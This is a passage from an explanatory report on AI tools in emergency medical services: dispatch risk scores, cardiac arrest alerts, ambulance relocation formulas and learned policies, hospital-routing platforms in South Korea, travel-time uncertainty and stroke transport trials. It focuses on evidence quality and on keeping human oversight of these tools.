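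Dispatchers chose the same patient as the tool in 80.9% of situations when they could see its scores and in 54.0% when the scores were hidden. Showing the scores therefore changed the choice in about 27 of every 100 situations, for a net gain of about six correct choices. The other changes either made no difference on this measure or cancelled each other out.

The researchers estimate that dispatchers would have been correct in 72.2% of situations if they had always followed the tool, with an odds ratio of 1.56 (1.21 to 2.00). All of that extra gain comes from the 19.1% of situations in which dispatchers overruled the tool, where its choice would have been correct about 20 percentage points more often than theirs. The researchers added this calculation after the trial, and they judged both choices by vital signs alone, so it doesn't show that dispatchers should stop overruling the tool. A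 nurse who prioritised a patient in severe pain could count as wrong even if most of her colleagues would have agreed with her.

The colour of a mark had almost no effect on whether dispatchers followed it. They followed 81.7% of red marks and 80.3% of orange ones, although red marks were correct more often (78.5% against 67.4%). The researchers estimated that following every red mark and leaving the orange cases to the dispatchers would have given the correct choice in 71.8% of situations, nearly as many as following every mark. This would also keep human judgement in the cases where the tool is weakest.

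The tool also needed maintenance. Its accuracy could have fallen as the patients or the nurses' way of writing notes changed, so a monitoring committee regularly compared the risk scores with patients' later vital signs, without looking at which group the patients were in. The committee suspected a decline early on, and the team retrained the model on newer data in December 2021 and again in June 2024, when the second centre joined. The team found no steady decline over the whole trial, and the committee identified no patient safety problems. These results therefore apply to a tool that people monitored and updated, and a service that installs one without doing so may get worse results.

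### What vital signs show about patients' health

In MADLAD, the "sickest" patient was the one with the highest National Early Warning Score (NEWS 2), which gives points for abnormal vital signs such as pulse, temperature and level of consciousness. The ambulance crew usually measured these on arrival. The score is a reasonable measure because other research has shown that it predicts patients' outcomes, and because the crews did not know which group a patient was in.

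Spangler and colleagues also chose NEWS because they had not trained the model to predict it, so it would not favour the tool over the dispatchers. But they had partly tuned the tool to NEWS by setting the weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1 to make the risk score behave like NEWS on past data, which reduces this advantage.

The trial shows that the ambulance went to the patient with worse vital signs somewhat more often with the tool. It doesn't show that anyone survived or recovered faster as a result. The average score was about 3, which is low, so for many patients the order may not have mattered. The main result also treats a one-point difference between two patients the same as a seven-point difference. Patients who got the first ambulance scored 1.08 points higher than the others with the tool and 0.62 points higher without it, but the difference between these two gaps was not statistically significant.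 Patients who waited longer also had more time to get worse before a crew arrived, so their scores may partly reflect the delay.

At the first centre, the researchers repeated the comparison with a score based on hospital admission, death, and what the crew found and did. The patient with the highest score got the first ambulance in 69.6% of situations with the tool and 63.0% without it. This comparison is more closely tied to patients' health, but it still measures which patient got the first ambulance, not whether getting it first helped them.

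### How little prospective testing there has been

These two trials are the only randomised ones among the 18 studies in Lee and colleagues' review. Eleven of the others built a model from past records and tested it on records from the same source. None of the eleven tested the model on data from another source or checked its calibration, such as whether about 20 in 100 patients with an estimated risk of 20% have the outcome. Two studies looked back at how a cardiac arrest tool had performed in use, and three relied on simulated calls or written scenarios. The review left out conference papers and preprints, so it may have missed some engineering work.

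Accuracy on past records can also hide a trade-off between overtriage and undertriage. In one of the eleven studies, by Wang and colleagues, the model classified 60.8% of cases correctly, against 47.6% for call-centre specialists. It overtriaged fewer cases than the specialists (31.1% against 45.7%) but undertriaged more (8.1% against 6.7%), a difference of 14 more undertriaged patients in every thousand.

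The evidence on language models is even thinner. In a study using written scenarios, GPT-4o Mini, an OpenAI model that is now well out of date, agreed with paramedics 76.5% of the time. Agreement rose to 93.8% where the paramedics were unanimous, so the model did worst in the cases that people also found hard.

### Where critical-care staff would accept a suggestion

Before building a tool, it helps to know when staff could use one. Wilson, Roach and colleagues (2026), in *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch*, studied this at the Welsh centre that sends out critical-care teams, who bring intensive-care treatment to the patient. Their researcher spent more than 50 hours getting to know the work, then recorded 22 hours of it in detail. Two people, one a clinician, watch a list of nearly 2,000 emergency calls a day and send a team to about 15 incidents.

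They usually open a call that looks serious on the list, listen in or ring the scene if the details warrant it, and then decide whether to send a team. On a busy day the list can hold 250 calls at once, but fewer than 50 fit on the screen.

Staff would accept a simple score next to each call to help with the first step, but they did not want software to suggest where to send a team. They thought a person could meaningfully oversee such a suggestion only if she had reviewed the information from the scene herself, or if the tool showed its reasoning and evidence, including whether the evidence came from a paramedic or a bystander. Checking all this takes time. A colleague can answer a challenge in a few words, but staff expected software to give long answers that would be hard to question.

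They also rely on information that no database contains, such as which team has an equipment fault and what a particular crew can really do. Background noise can matter too. If a baby is crying during a call about a choking child, the clinician will want to know whether that baby is the patient, because crying shows that the child can breathe.

The staff were discussing a tool that did not yet exist, so the study is evidence of what they would accept but does not test whether it would work. In an earlier attempt at the same step, call-takers could flag calls for the critical-care staff, but they flagged many that did not need a team and missed many that did. The service eventually removed the function.

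Using a score to choose which calls to open could also make undertriage harder to notice. If the score is too low, the clinician may never open the call and so miss the evidence that would have made her disagree. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that routine records rarely show which patients should have had a team but did not get one. They think clinicians could give feedback each shift on a few calls where they disagreed with the score. But a clinician can give an informed view only on calls she has examined, so she would also need to open a random sample of low-scoring calls.

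### When advice stops being advice

Advice comes close to autonomous action when staff have no time to question it, as with the flood dispatcher who had eleven calls waiting. In *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls*, dispatchers said heavy workloads and strict time limits made it harder to gather essential information and to seek guidance when in doubt.

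In MADLAD, the median time from pressing the button to sending the ambulance was 96 seconds with the tool and 202 seconds without it. The researchers took this as a sign that the tool speeds up decisions, and a shorter wait is a benefit. But the times would also fall if dispatchers and nurses discussed the patients less. A service that adopts a similar tool might drop the discussion because the screen already shows an answer, which would remove a check that was in place when the researchers measured the benefit.

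Staff also need enough information to disagree with the tool. The Copenhagen dispatcher got no reasons with the alert, but she could still ask the caller whether the patient was breathing. If a dispatcher sees a ranking but cannot read the notes or reach the nurse, she has no basis for choosing anyone other than the top-ranked patient.

A service can test whether staff are still using their judgement by checking whether they overrule weak suggestions more often than strong ones. The red and orange marks in the MADLAD trial showed that staff did not, even though they could consult the nurses. A seemingly healthy rate of disagreement, such as the 19.1% in that trial, is therefore not enough to show that staff are catching the tool's errors.

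Staff may also come to treat a missing alert as an all-clear. The Copenhagen tool missed 15% of arrests, or about 167 of the 1,110. Only about one in a thousand of all unflagged calls was an arrest, but a missing alert is much less reassuring when the call already sounds serious. Suppose a caller reports that his father has collapsed and is breathing strangely, and that 300 of every 1,000 such calls are arrests (another invented figure). At its average accuracy, the tool would produce no alert for 45 of those arrests and 682 of the other 700 calls, so about one in 16 of the calls without an alert would still be an arrest. If dispatchers took the missing alert as an all-clear and stopped asking questions, those 45 patients might get no compressions until the ambulance arrived.

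Even this estimate is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that the tool is equally good on all kinds of call. Language barriers and reports of normal breathing were common in the arrests that it missed, and both can mislead a dispatcher too. Without seeing any alert, dispatchers in the trial recognised 90.5% of the arrests that the tool had flagged, but only 77.5% of all arrests. The two sets of calls are not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that the tool and the dispatchers tend to miss the same patients, in which case the tool would help least on the calls where dispatchers most need it.

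The Copenhagen trial could not measure the harm from dispatchers being falsely reassured when no alert appeared, because it compared only calls on which the tool had raised an alert, whether shown or hidden. Its dispatchers also had little reason to be reassured, since a missing alert could mean that the tool had found nothing, that the trial's randomisation had hidden the alert, or that the tool was down, as it was for about a quarter of calls because the servers were too small. In ordinary use, with a reliable tool and every alert shown, staff would find the absence of an alert more convincing. A service has to tell them when the tool is not running, but a light showing that it is running may lead them to treat the absence of an alert as a completed check. The safest rule is to ask the same questions about consciousness and breathing on every call. An alert can then prompt the dispatcher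 to act sooner, but the lack of one is never a reason to skip a question.

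## Positioning ambulances and crews before they are needed

When an ambulance crew finishes a job, it traditionally drives back to its station and waits. Pre-positioning software works out which parts of the area have lost cover and suggests a better place to wait. Because there is no patient yet, the dispatcher can't check the suggestion against a patient's condition and can only judge the forecast and arithmetic behind it.

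### From a forecast to a suggested move

*A Review of Incident Prediction, Resource Allocation, and Dispatch Models* (Mukhopadhyay, Pettet and colleagues, 2020) describes a process that starts with forecasting how many incidents each place will have in a given period. The forecasting model uses past incidents and features such as weather, traffic and time of day. Many researchers use Poisson regression, a standard model for counts, which assumes that the variance of the counts equals their mean. Crash counts usually vary more than that, so the model can underestimate how high the count could be on a bad night.

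The next step turns the forecast into a coverage score for any arrangement of ambulances. One widely used score comes from a model that Daskin published in 1983. Let d be the demand in a district, meaning the number of calls expected there, and let q be the probability that an ambulance is busy. If k ambulances can reach the district in time, the probability that all of them are busy is q^k, so on average they cover d(1 − q^k) calls. The k-th ambulance adds the difference between the cover with it and the cover without it:

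d(1 − q^k) − d(1 − q^(k−1)) = d(1 − q)q^(k−1)

Suppose q is 0.4, and two districts too far apart to share an ambulance expect 10 and 5 calls. The formula gives the number of covered calls each ambulance would add.

| Ambulance in the district | Busy district (d = 10) | Quiet district (d = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Second | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Third | 0.96 | 0.48 |

The service's first ambulance goes to the busy district, where it adds 6.0. The second goes to the quiet district, where it adds 3.0, compared with 2.4 in the busy district. The third goes to the busy district, where it adds 2.4, compared with 1.2 in the quiet district.

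The answer changes if ambulances are busy more often, with the switch at q = 0.5. At q = 0.6, the second ambulance adds 2.4 in the busy district and only 2.0 in the quiet one, so both ambulances wait in the busy district. The same formula that places an ambulance in each district on an ordinary day can therefore leave the quiet district with none when demand is high.

The formula also assumes that ambulances are busy independently of one another, which is untrue when a motorway pile-up occupies six at once. More elaborate models have a similar weakness. *Policies for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty* (2026) uses a model that treats stations as independent, and acknowledges that the model may be inaccurate, mainly when ambulances are in short supply.

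In the last step, the software searches for the arrangement with the best score. Pettet and colleagues calculate that 20 ambulances and 30 waiting places allow about 7 × 10^25 arrangements, far too many to compare. A simpler method is to consider one ambulance at a time, work out what it would add at each station, and suggest the best station.

### Twelve weeks in Flevoland

In 2015, the Dutch ambulance region of Flevoland tested two policies for proactively relocating ambulances in live operations, alternating between them in three-week stages (van Buuren, Jagtenberg and colleagues, 2018, *Ambulance Dispatch Center Pilots Proactive Relocation Policies to Enhance Effectiveness*). One policy used the coverage formula with q set at 0.3. Jagtenberg, Bhulai and van der Mei (2015), in *An Efficient Heuristic for Real-Time Ambulance Redeployment*, had found that the formula performed 16.8% better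 than fixed stations in a simulated city. The other policy was based on how quickly the nearest ambulance could reach each postcode, and also counted crews about to finish at a hospital.

Neither policy used a machine-learning forecast. The researchers assumed that each postcode's share of demand equalled its share of the population, so the pilot tested the coverage calculation and the suggested moves but not machine-learning prediction.

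Each suggestion appeared on the dispatcher's screen as an arrow from an ambulance to a station. Dispatchers made the final decision, but the pilot required them to follow the suggestions unless they knew something the system didn't, such as that a shift was about to end. They followed every suggestion in the first stage. Crews complained that they were moving too often, so the researchers set the software to suggest a move only if its expected benefit reached a minimum.

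| | Before the pilot | Stage 1 (formula) | Stage 2 (other policy) | Stage 3 (formula) | Stage 4 (other policy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent calls reached within 15 minutes | 94.4% | 97.2% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 96.8% |
| Urgent calls in three weeks | 579 | 596 | 619 | 668 | 682 |
| Moves in three weeks | 422 | 480 | 353 | 360 | 328 |

Late arrivals fell from about 32 in a typical three-week period to between 17 and 27, even though there were more calls and, after the first stage, fewer moves. Over the whole of 2015, the region met the Dutch target of 95% for the first time.

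However, the pilot had no control group. It compared January to August with September to December, in a region whose on-time share had already risen from 92% to 94% over the previous four years. Crews were on strike during the last three stages. The new screen also showed every available ambulance on one map, which in some situations gave dispatchers locations they could not otherwise have found, and the map alone may have helped. The software probably accounts for some of the improvement, but the pilot cannot show how much.

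The dispatchers' perfect compliance in the first stage is also hard to interpret, because they had been told to comply. They reported that the arrows often matched their own judgement, and that when the two differed they came to prefer the software's choice. But dispatchers who move a crew never see what would have happened if it had stayed where it was. They therefore learn less from experience about these suggestions than about cardiac arrest alerts, which the caller or the crew soon confirms or contradicts.

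Flevoland kept the software. The Dutch trade publication Computable reports that the region has used it since 2016 and that a company called Stokhos is developing it further. Two of the pilot's researchers co-founded Stokhos.

Field tests of this kind are rare. Becker, Kurland and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic ambulance relocation*, reviewed 21 studies and found at most two that had tested a method in live operation. None reported what happened to patients. Reported time savings ranged from 44 to 160 seconds, and in the study with the largest saving, ambulances also drove 8% to 32% farther.

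### What a learned policy adds

A program can learn where to send ambulances from examples of good decisions instead of applying a formula. Rautenstrauß and Schiffer (2025), in *Optimization-Augmented Machine Learning for Vehicle Operations in Emergency Medical Services*, took real 911 calls from San Francisco and worked out, with full hindsight, which ambulance should have gone to each call and where it should have waited afterwards. They then trained a neural network to match those decisions as closely as possible using only information available at the time. Its inputs include how many free ambulances are near a station and how many calls have come from the area in recent hours.

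The researchers tested the network in simulation on two weeks of calls that it had not seen. They compared it with two simple rules. Both send the nearest free ambulance, but after the job one returns it to its home station and the other sends it to the closest station. With only 25 ambulances, half the city's real fleet, the network cut the average response time by these amounts:

| | Compared with returning home | Compared with the closest station |
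|---|---|---|
| Midnight to 6 a.m. | 13.0% | 8.0% |
| Noon to 6 p.m. | 7.3% | 2.5% |

With all 50 ambulances, the best models cut it by up to 19% and 28% respectively. The study's headline figure of "up to 30%" therefore describes a favourable case. The gain was smallest in the afternoon with the reduced fleet, when ambulances were busy more than half the time and the service most needed help.

A network trained only on perfect decisions has no examples of the situations that follow a poor one. Rautenstrauß and Schiffer therefore added examples of how to recover from poor decisions. This improved the network's performance with 25 ambulances but generally worsened it with 50, presumably because a single mistake matters less when other ambulances are nearby.

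The simulation leaves out some delays that real ambulances face. Every vehicle drives at 30 km/h in a straight line and sets off the moment a call arrives. Such omissions are common. *A Realistic Discrete Event Simulation model for Ambulance Location and Deployment* (De Santis, Iannazzo and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which 66% of studies ignored the time spent questioning the caller and 78% ignored the crew's preparation time. Leaving out these delays exaggerates the percentage of time saved by any tool that shortens the drive. If a better position cuts a drive from eight minutes to six, the saving is 25% when only the drive is counted. If answering the call and getting the crew into the vehicle take another four minutes, the total response time falls from twelve minutes to ten, a saving of 17%.

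De Santis and colleagues tested both adding and moving ambulances in a simulation of the Italian province of Rieti, which has 13 ambulances. The simulated ambulances reached about 67% of urgent calls within 20 minutes, compared with 62% in the province's real records. Adding an ambulance at the fire station in the main town raised the simulated share by 7.6 percentage points. Moving an existing ambulance there from the nearest base raised it by only 2.0 points and made some other response-time measures worse. Two similar moves elsewhere in the province did not significantly change the share of urgent calls reached within 20 minutes. These were permanent changes of base, so the results are limited evidence about hour-by-hour moves, but a service that is short of ambulances should not expect software to make up for the shortage.

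### Opening hospital capacity on a forecast

Hospitals can act ahead of demand too. Many have a full capacity protocol, a set of emergency measures that they usually start once the emergency department is already crowded. Aram, Vural and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machine Learning-Guided Proactive Full Capacity Protocols Mitigate Emergency Department Overcrowding?*, simulated a year at a large US hospital to see whether starting the protocol earlier would help. Their protocol adds ten hallway beds and five temporary nurses, and cancels transfers from other hospitals.

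In the conventional version, the protocol starts when the number of people waiting passes a threshold, such as the average of the last 48 hours plus two standard deviations. In the early version, it starts if a model forecasts, for two hours in a row, that the number will be above the threshold six hours later, or if the queue has grown for four hours and more than 80% of treatment rooms are in use. The second trigger needs no machine learning, and the study does not separate its effect from the forecast's.

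Starting early made crowding steadier and reduced the time above that threshold by about 5%. The hospital used the protocol about ten more times in the year, but each use was about two hours shorter. Patients' average stay fell by about four minutes, from a typical five and a half hours, and their average wait fell by less than one minute, but neither change was statistically significant.

Even that result comes from a simulation in which staff comply fully and every bed and nurse becomes available at once after three hours of preparation. In a real hospital, the nurses may arrive one at a time, or a ward manager may refuse to release them because the department still looks calm. The simulated benefits weakened when the researchers lengthened the preparation time, so partial compliance would probably weaken them further. Aram and colleagues plan a live pilot, which could measure how often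 staff follow the forecast.

### Can the service simply reverse a wrong move?

Pre-positioning arguably needs less checking than advice about a live case. If a dispatcher sends a crew to the wrong station, she can call it back. No patient is waiting when she decides, she usually has time to think, and most wrong moves will do no harm because no emergency call comes in before the crew returns.

The argument is right about most single moves. In an invented example, a quiet district gets one call every ten hours, one call in twenty is life-threatening, and the district's only crew is away for four hours. The chance of a life-threatening call in that time is about 2%. But a service that makes 100 such moves a month should expect about two of these calls. It has to weigh those two patients against any patients its crews reach sooner from their new positions.

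Calling the crew back does not undo the delay for those two patients. The dispatcher learns that the move was wrong only when the emergency call arrives, and the crew needs as long to return as it took to leave. Rautenstrauß and Schiffer cite Canadian research in which each extra minute before defibrillation reduced the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest by 23%.

The Flevoland version of the coverage formula keeps ambulances near the cities and covers rural areas only when enough are free. When q is 0.3, a district with less than 30% of the city's demand gets its first ambulance only after the city has two, and a district with less than 9% gets one only after the city has three. These thresholds don't apply if one station covers both the district and the city.

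A minimum-cover rule addresses this directly by forbidding any move that would leave a district with fewer than a set number of ambulances able to reach it within a set time. The rule can reduce total coverage only slightly. In the earlier example with q at 0.6, keeping one ambulance in each district covers 6.0 calls on average, compared with 6.4 when both are in the busy district. But a minimum of one ambulance gives a district little protection. If q is 0.4, a single ambulance has a 40% chance of being busy, while two have a 16% chance of both being busy. Rautenstrauß and Schiffer required two ambulances within ten minutes of every district when they chose the home stations, but the learned policy could then move ambulances without keeping to that minimum.

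The rule must count each ambulance at its current location. The Flevoland software counted a moving ambulance as already at its destination. That is sensible for planning the next hour, but it would let a district pass the test while its ambulance was still half an hour away. The service should check cover whenever an ambulance leaves for a call, as well as when one becomes free. Van Barneveld, Jagtenberg and colleagues found in simulations that giving ambulances more opportunities to relocate is highly beneficial, particularly in rural areas.

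A service can recall a crew only if the road back is open. If it moves two crews across a river before a flood and the water then closes the bridge, they cannot return when they may be needed most. Fire engines that a commander places ahead of a wildfire, as in the European Commission's examples, can be cut off in the same way. The software may not account for a closed road. The Flevoland tool, for example, took its driving times between postcodes from a table calculated in advance. Pettet and colleagues add that disasters can disrupt communications, so the order to return may not arrive. They have developed a partly decentralised method that lets ambulances keep working with limited contact.

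The service needs minimum cover on each side of any bridge, tunnel or pass that could close, even if the usual driving time suggests that one crew could serve both. It also needs a supervisor who can veto a move because of something that isn't in the data, such as a police warning about a bridge. She can do this only if the screen shows the cover lost in the district the crew is leaving as well as the cover gained where it is going, so an arrow to the new station isn't enough. Flevoland's busiest stage had about 23 moves a day, which one person could review on a quiet shift but probably not during a storm. If the supervisor hasn't answered, the crew should stay where it is.

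Sending a tired crew back to its station after a relocation means a second drive. Becker and colleagues note that a crew waiting away from its station may have no toilet, kitchen or place to rest, and that only one model in their review accounted for shifts and night rest. Relocation does not always increase workload, however, and one study found that it cut ambulances' total working time by about 9% per shift.

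In Flevoland, the software could not move sleeping crews or send others to a station where colleagues were asleep, and it left out crews on overtime. But it didn't account for limits on working hours within long shifts or ensure that crews were back by the end of their shifts, so dispatchers had to remember both. Overtime did not rise during the pilot, but a service should still build rest periods into the software as fixed limits, because a dispatcher with calls waiting has a strong reason to overlook them. Requiring a minimum benefit for each move also helps. After Flevoland introduced this rule, crews moved so rarely that some asked whether the pilot had ended early.

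Past calls show where people rang for an ambulance, which may differ from where they needed one. De Santis and colleagues divided Rieti into 446 squares and dropped those with no recorded calls, leaving 272 points where the simulation could place an emergency. This is reasonable for reproducing a past year, but in a live tool it would set demand to zero in the squares without calls, and the formula would add nothing for covering them. If people in a neighbourhood have stopped calling because ambulances come late, a forecast based on their calls could keep ambulances away. Learned policies can also go out of date as a city changes, and Pettet and colleagues warn that this may happen before a service starts using one.

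A small forecasting error can change where an ambulance is sent. In the first example, the quiet district gets the second ambulance because the forecast there is 5 calls. If the forecast were 3, an ambulance there would add only 1.8, so it would go to the busy district instead.

A supervisor's veto gives little protection against this kind of error, because she has learned the area from the same calls and nothing on her screen looks wrong. Minimum cover works better if the service sets it from population and driving times, independently of the forecast. The service could also give every inhabited area a minimum level of demand. Flevoland estimated all demand from population, which avoids relying on past calls but ignores differences between residents, such as age.

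The service can use its vehicle location records to find the remaining errors. For each late arrival, it can check whether a closer ambulance would have been free if the software had not moved it, and for each on-time arrival, whether a move was the reason. Without the first check, a delay caused by a move looks like any other delay, and nobody has a reason to reverse the next move.

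## Choosing the hospital for an ambulance patient

A wrong choice of hospital delays care for a patient who is already in the ambulance, whereas a badly placed ambulance harms someone only if an emergency happens where few other ambulances are nearby. Crews often choose the hospital by phoning one emergency department after another until one agrees to take the patient. Routing software is meant to replace those calls with a ranked list of hospitals.

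### What a recommendation has to combine

The software needs data on the likely diagnosis, the driving times, the treatments each hospital offers, and whether the hospital can provide them right now. The last two are easy to confuse, but a hospital that performs emergency heart procedures can't help if its only cardiologist on duty is already operating. Information about current capacity can go out of date in minutes, while a list of treatments may stay accurate for a year.

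If the diagnosis is certain, the software can rule out the hospitals that can't treat it and pick the nearest of the rest. Usually the diagnosis is uncertain, and the choice depends on how likely the patient is to need a specialist. In a made-up example, the nearest hospital is 12 minutes away and the specialist centre is 35 minutes away. A patient who goes to the nearest hospital but turns out to need a specialist must be transferred, which adds 90 minutes. If p is the probability of needing a specialist, the expected time to reach suitable care is 12 + 90p minutes when going to the nearest hospital first and 35 minutes when going straight to the specialist centre. The specialist centre is therefore the better choice when p is above 23/90, or about 26%.

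| Situation | Near hospital | Specialist centre | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | 12 + 90p | 35 | 26% |
| 20-minute delay on the road to the centre | 12 + 90p | 55 | 48% |
| The same delay, which also slows the transfer | 12 + 110p | 55 | 39% |
| Specialist unit closed | 12 + 90p | 35 + 90p | None |

For a patient with a 40% chance of needing the specialist, the expected time in normal conditions is 48 minutes via the near hospital and 35 minutes via the centre, so the crew should drive to the centre. The road delay raises the expected time via the centre to 55 minutes, which makes the near hospital the better choice.

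If the specialist unit is closed, a patient who needs it must transfer from the centre (assumed to add 90 minutes as well). The expected times are then 71 minutes for the centre and 48 for the other hospital. The centre is 23 minutes slower at every value of p, so recommending it would be wrong even with a perfect diagnosis. If the software has only a probability c that the unit is closed, the break-even value of p becomes 23 ÷ (90 × (1 − c)), or about 51% when c is 50%.

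The value of p often comes from a short examination. For strokes, paramedics may use the RACE scale, which scores signs such as a drooping face or a weak arm. A high score suggests that a clot has blocked one of the brain's large arteries. *A Bayesian conditional probability simulation framework for pre-hospital stroke transport decisions* (Çalışır, 2026) cites a study of 357 patients, 21% of whom had such a blockage. The scale flagged 85% of the patients with a blockage and wrongly flagged 32% of the others, so a patient with a high score had a 42% chance of a blockage. That is enough to justify the longer drive in normal conditions but not with the road delay. In a service where only 10% of the patients had a blockage, the same score would mean a chance of about 23%, and the near hospital would be the better choice even without the delay.

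The calculation also treats every minute of delay as equally harmful. If a minute's delay does twice as much damage to a patient who needs the specialist as to one who doesn't, the break-even probability in normal conditions falls from 26% to about 15%. How much weight to give each patient's delay is a judgement that users can't see in the ranking, as with the weights in the MADLAD risk score.

### Systems in South Korea, Japan and Canada

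South Korea has done much of the work on such tools because ambulance crews there have had serious trouble finding hospitals that will accept their patients. An early system from Yonsei University's medical centre classified patients by severity and automatically selected the nearest suitable hospital, allowing for crowding. According to Smart City Korea's *스마트 응급 의료 시스템* (2023), services in parts of Seoul, Goyang and Gwangju used it in about 3,400 emergency cases. The number of cases does not show whether patients benefited.

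A newer platform, SAVE-R, comes from Kyungpook National University Hospital in Daegu. Dong-Ilbo's *AI에 응급환자 증상 말하니 “심근경색 의심” 이송병원 추천* (2026) describes a staged demonstration in June. An actor clutching his chest told a paramedic he felt sick and short of breath. The software took his symptoms and history from the conversation and rated him at level 2 of 5, meaning urgent. After the paramedic recorded a heart tracing, it displayed a warning of a suspected heart attack. When she searched for a destination, it ranked three hospitals by emergency department crowding, distance and resources. Staff at one of them pressed "accept", received his data and began preparing for surgery.

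The paramedic picks from the list, and an emergency doctor and a specialist at the hospital decide whether to accept the patient, according to 신 (2026), in *[현장] 복지부, AI로 119·응급실 잇는다…응급환자 이송 '골든타임' 20분 단축*. A separate rule applies if hospitals refuse the patient or a request goes unanswered for 15 minutes. That is a long wait compared with the 23 minutes that separate the two hospitals in the example above. The developers forecast that the platform will save about 20 minutes per patient. They planned a trial with six emergency centres and 30 ambulances, to start in July 2026 at the earliest.

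These approvals cover different parts of the decision. The paramedic can see whether the suggested diagnosis fits the patient, and the hospital's doctors know whether they have the staff and room. Neither can easily notice that the best hospital is missing from the list. If the speech recognition transcribes a symptom incorrectly and the software ranks hospitals for the wrong condition, a hospital with enough staff and room may accept a patient who should have gone elsewhere. Dong-A Ilbo reports that diagnostic accuracy is currently above 90% and says both speech recognition and diagnosis still need work.

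The national government wants a platform of this kind for the whole country, but reports differ on what it will do. In July, Seoul Shinmun's *AI로 ‘응급실 뺑뺑이’ 막는다…구급차 갈 병원 실시간 배정* (2026) described a system that automatically assigns the hospital. In August, 정 (2026), in *응급이송 통합 AI 플랫폼 구축…'응급실 뺑뺑이' 사라질까*, wrote that it would support the choice of hospital in real time. The two systems would need very different safeguards, because an automatic assignment is advice only if crews can refuse it.

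South Korean regions also differ in who chooses the hospital. A three-month pilot planned for March 2026 in Gwangju and the two Jeolla provinces gave regional control rooms this choice for the most severe patients, according to Asia Business Daily's *When Severe Emergency Patients Occur, Regional Situation Rooms Will Directly Select Destination*. Herald Business reports that ambulance crews choose in North Gyeongsang, and that two control centres step in together if this causes a delay. A national tool would therefore have to show the reasons for its recommendations to a paramedic in one province and to a control-room doctor or official in another.

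Other projects do not recommend a destination, or have not yet tested the recommendation in the field. A prototype from Severance Hospital in Seoul combines ten AI models, one of which suggests hospitals. According to 민, in *구급차서 응급실까지… 환자 신속치료 돕는 AI 개발*, crews who tried it gave the whole platform 86 points for satisfaction and judged the suggestions usable as a reference. Their opinion matters for adoption, but it doesn't show how often the suggested hospital was the right one. In Daejeon, the fire department announced that its hospital-finding system would start with four hospitals and with patients at levels 3 to 5, the less severe levels (Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Fire Department Introduces 119 Emergency Smart System*). A mistake should usually do these patients less harm than it would do more severe cases.

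In Gyeonggi Province, paramedics have used AI since March 2026 to read heart tracings in the ambulance. Emergency doctors at the receiving hospital make the final reading and decide on transport. *AI in an Ambulance Saved a Life* (Jang, 2026) reports that crews used the tool 872 times in seven months, and that 88 of those cases led to advance contact with the hospital about a suspected serious condition. A woman in her nineties had a blocked artery reopened 44 minutes after she arrived. These figures come from the hospital and have no comparison group, so they cannot show how much time the AI saved. Another patient's tracing looked normal when he reached the hospital, but one recorded at the scene, while he was still in pain, pointed to heart disease. A routing tool that kept only the later tracing would have lost that evidence.

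The fire department in Koriyama, Japan, has taken a simpler approach. Since February 2026, its crews have sent hospitals text and photographs from a tablet instead of describing the patient by telephone, and Koriyama Fire Department's *デジタルの力で病院選定をスムーズに* reports that they now settle on a hospital faster. People still choose the destination. Software from DESTINE Health, a company in Calgary, Canada, compares the two stroke routes in much the same way as the example above. In *Rural Computed Tomography*, researchers used a version adapted to Norway's hospitals to plan where to put rural scanners. This is a safer use than routing live patients because planners have months to question the answer.

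### How far to trust the driving time

The 35-minute drive in the example is a prediction. In *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Emergency Medical Dispatch*, published in October, Abid, Holmgren and colleagues (2026) describe a method for attaching a range to such predictions. They used 20,738 ambulance trips from 2020 and 2021 in Skåne, southern Sweden. Their best model, a neural network, predicted travel time from the start and end areas, the trip's priority, the day and hour, the distance and a stored Google estimate. Its predictions were off by 4.4 minutes on average.

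The researchers used conformal prediction to get the range. They trained the model on 70% of the trips and measured its errors on another 15%. A margin of 8.8 minutes covered 90% of those errors, so they set the range at 8.8 minutes either side of each new prediction. On the final 15% of trips, the actual time fell inside the range in 89.1% of cases, close to the target of 90%.

In the longest quarter of trips, only about 83% of the real times fell inside the range, which is below that average. Errors grow with distance, but the margin was the same for every trip, so the ranges were wider than necessary for short trips and too narrow for long ones. Setting a separate margin for each priority level didn't solve this. A third version estimated a lower and an upper limit for each trip before making the correction. It kept coverage between 88.9% and 91.6% in all four distance groups, but its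 ranges were somewhat wider.

Long trips matter most for hospital routing because taking a patient past the nearest hospital means a longer drive. If the 8.8-minute margin applies to the specialist centre in the example, the drive could take about 26 to 44 minutes, and the break-even probability could be anywhere from 16% to 35%. The travel-time prediction therefore doesn't establish which hospital is better for a patient with a 25% chance of needing the specialist, and a tool that displays only "35 minutes" doesn't show this uncertainty.

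Rare routes could be another weak point, and a crew that bypasses its usual hospital may well be on one. As a first check, Abid and colleagues applied one crude range, based only on the average and spread of all trips, to every route. It covered 96.5% of trips overall but only 44.2% on routes that appeared one to five times in the records. These figures are for the crude range, not the finished method, which the researchers checked by priority and distance.

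The model has no live traffic or weather data, and the researchers acknowledge that it can't account for a major road closure. They also removed trips with an average speed below 5 km/h or above 150 km/h, since a crew that presses the arrival button late can make a normal trip look much longer than it was. This is sensible, but a live tool can't exclude such trips in advance, so its real coverage may be a little lower. No one has yet tested whether dispatchers make better choices when they see the range.

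### When good data do not settle the destination

Better estimates of time and diagnosis would not settle which destination is better for patients. Stroke is the best-studied case. Most hospitals that treat strokes can give a drug that dissolves clots (thrombolysis), but only specialist centres can pull a clot out through a catheter (thrombectomy). Both treatments work best early. Compared with going straight to a specialist centre, going to the nearest hospital first gets the patient the drug sooner but delays thrombectomy.

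The RACECAT trial, run in rural and small-town Catalonia between 2017 and 2020, compared taking patients directly to a specialist centre with taking them to a local stroke centre. Pérez de la Ossa, Abilleira and colleagues randomised 1,401 patients whom ambulance crews suspected of having a blocked large artery (*Effect of Direct Transportation to Thrombectomy-Capable Center vs Local Stroke Center*, 2022). The median estimated drive was 61 minutes to the specialist centre and 17 minutes to the local one (*Workflow Times and Outcomes in Patients Triaged for a Suspected Severe Stroke*, 2022).

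| | Direct to specialist centre | Nearest stroke hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Received thrombolysis* | 47.5% | 60.4% |
| Received thrombectomy* | 48.8% | 39.4% |
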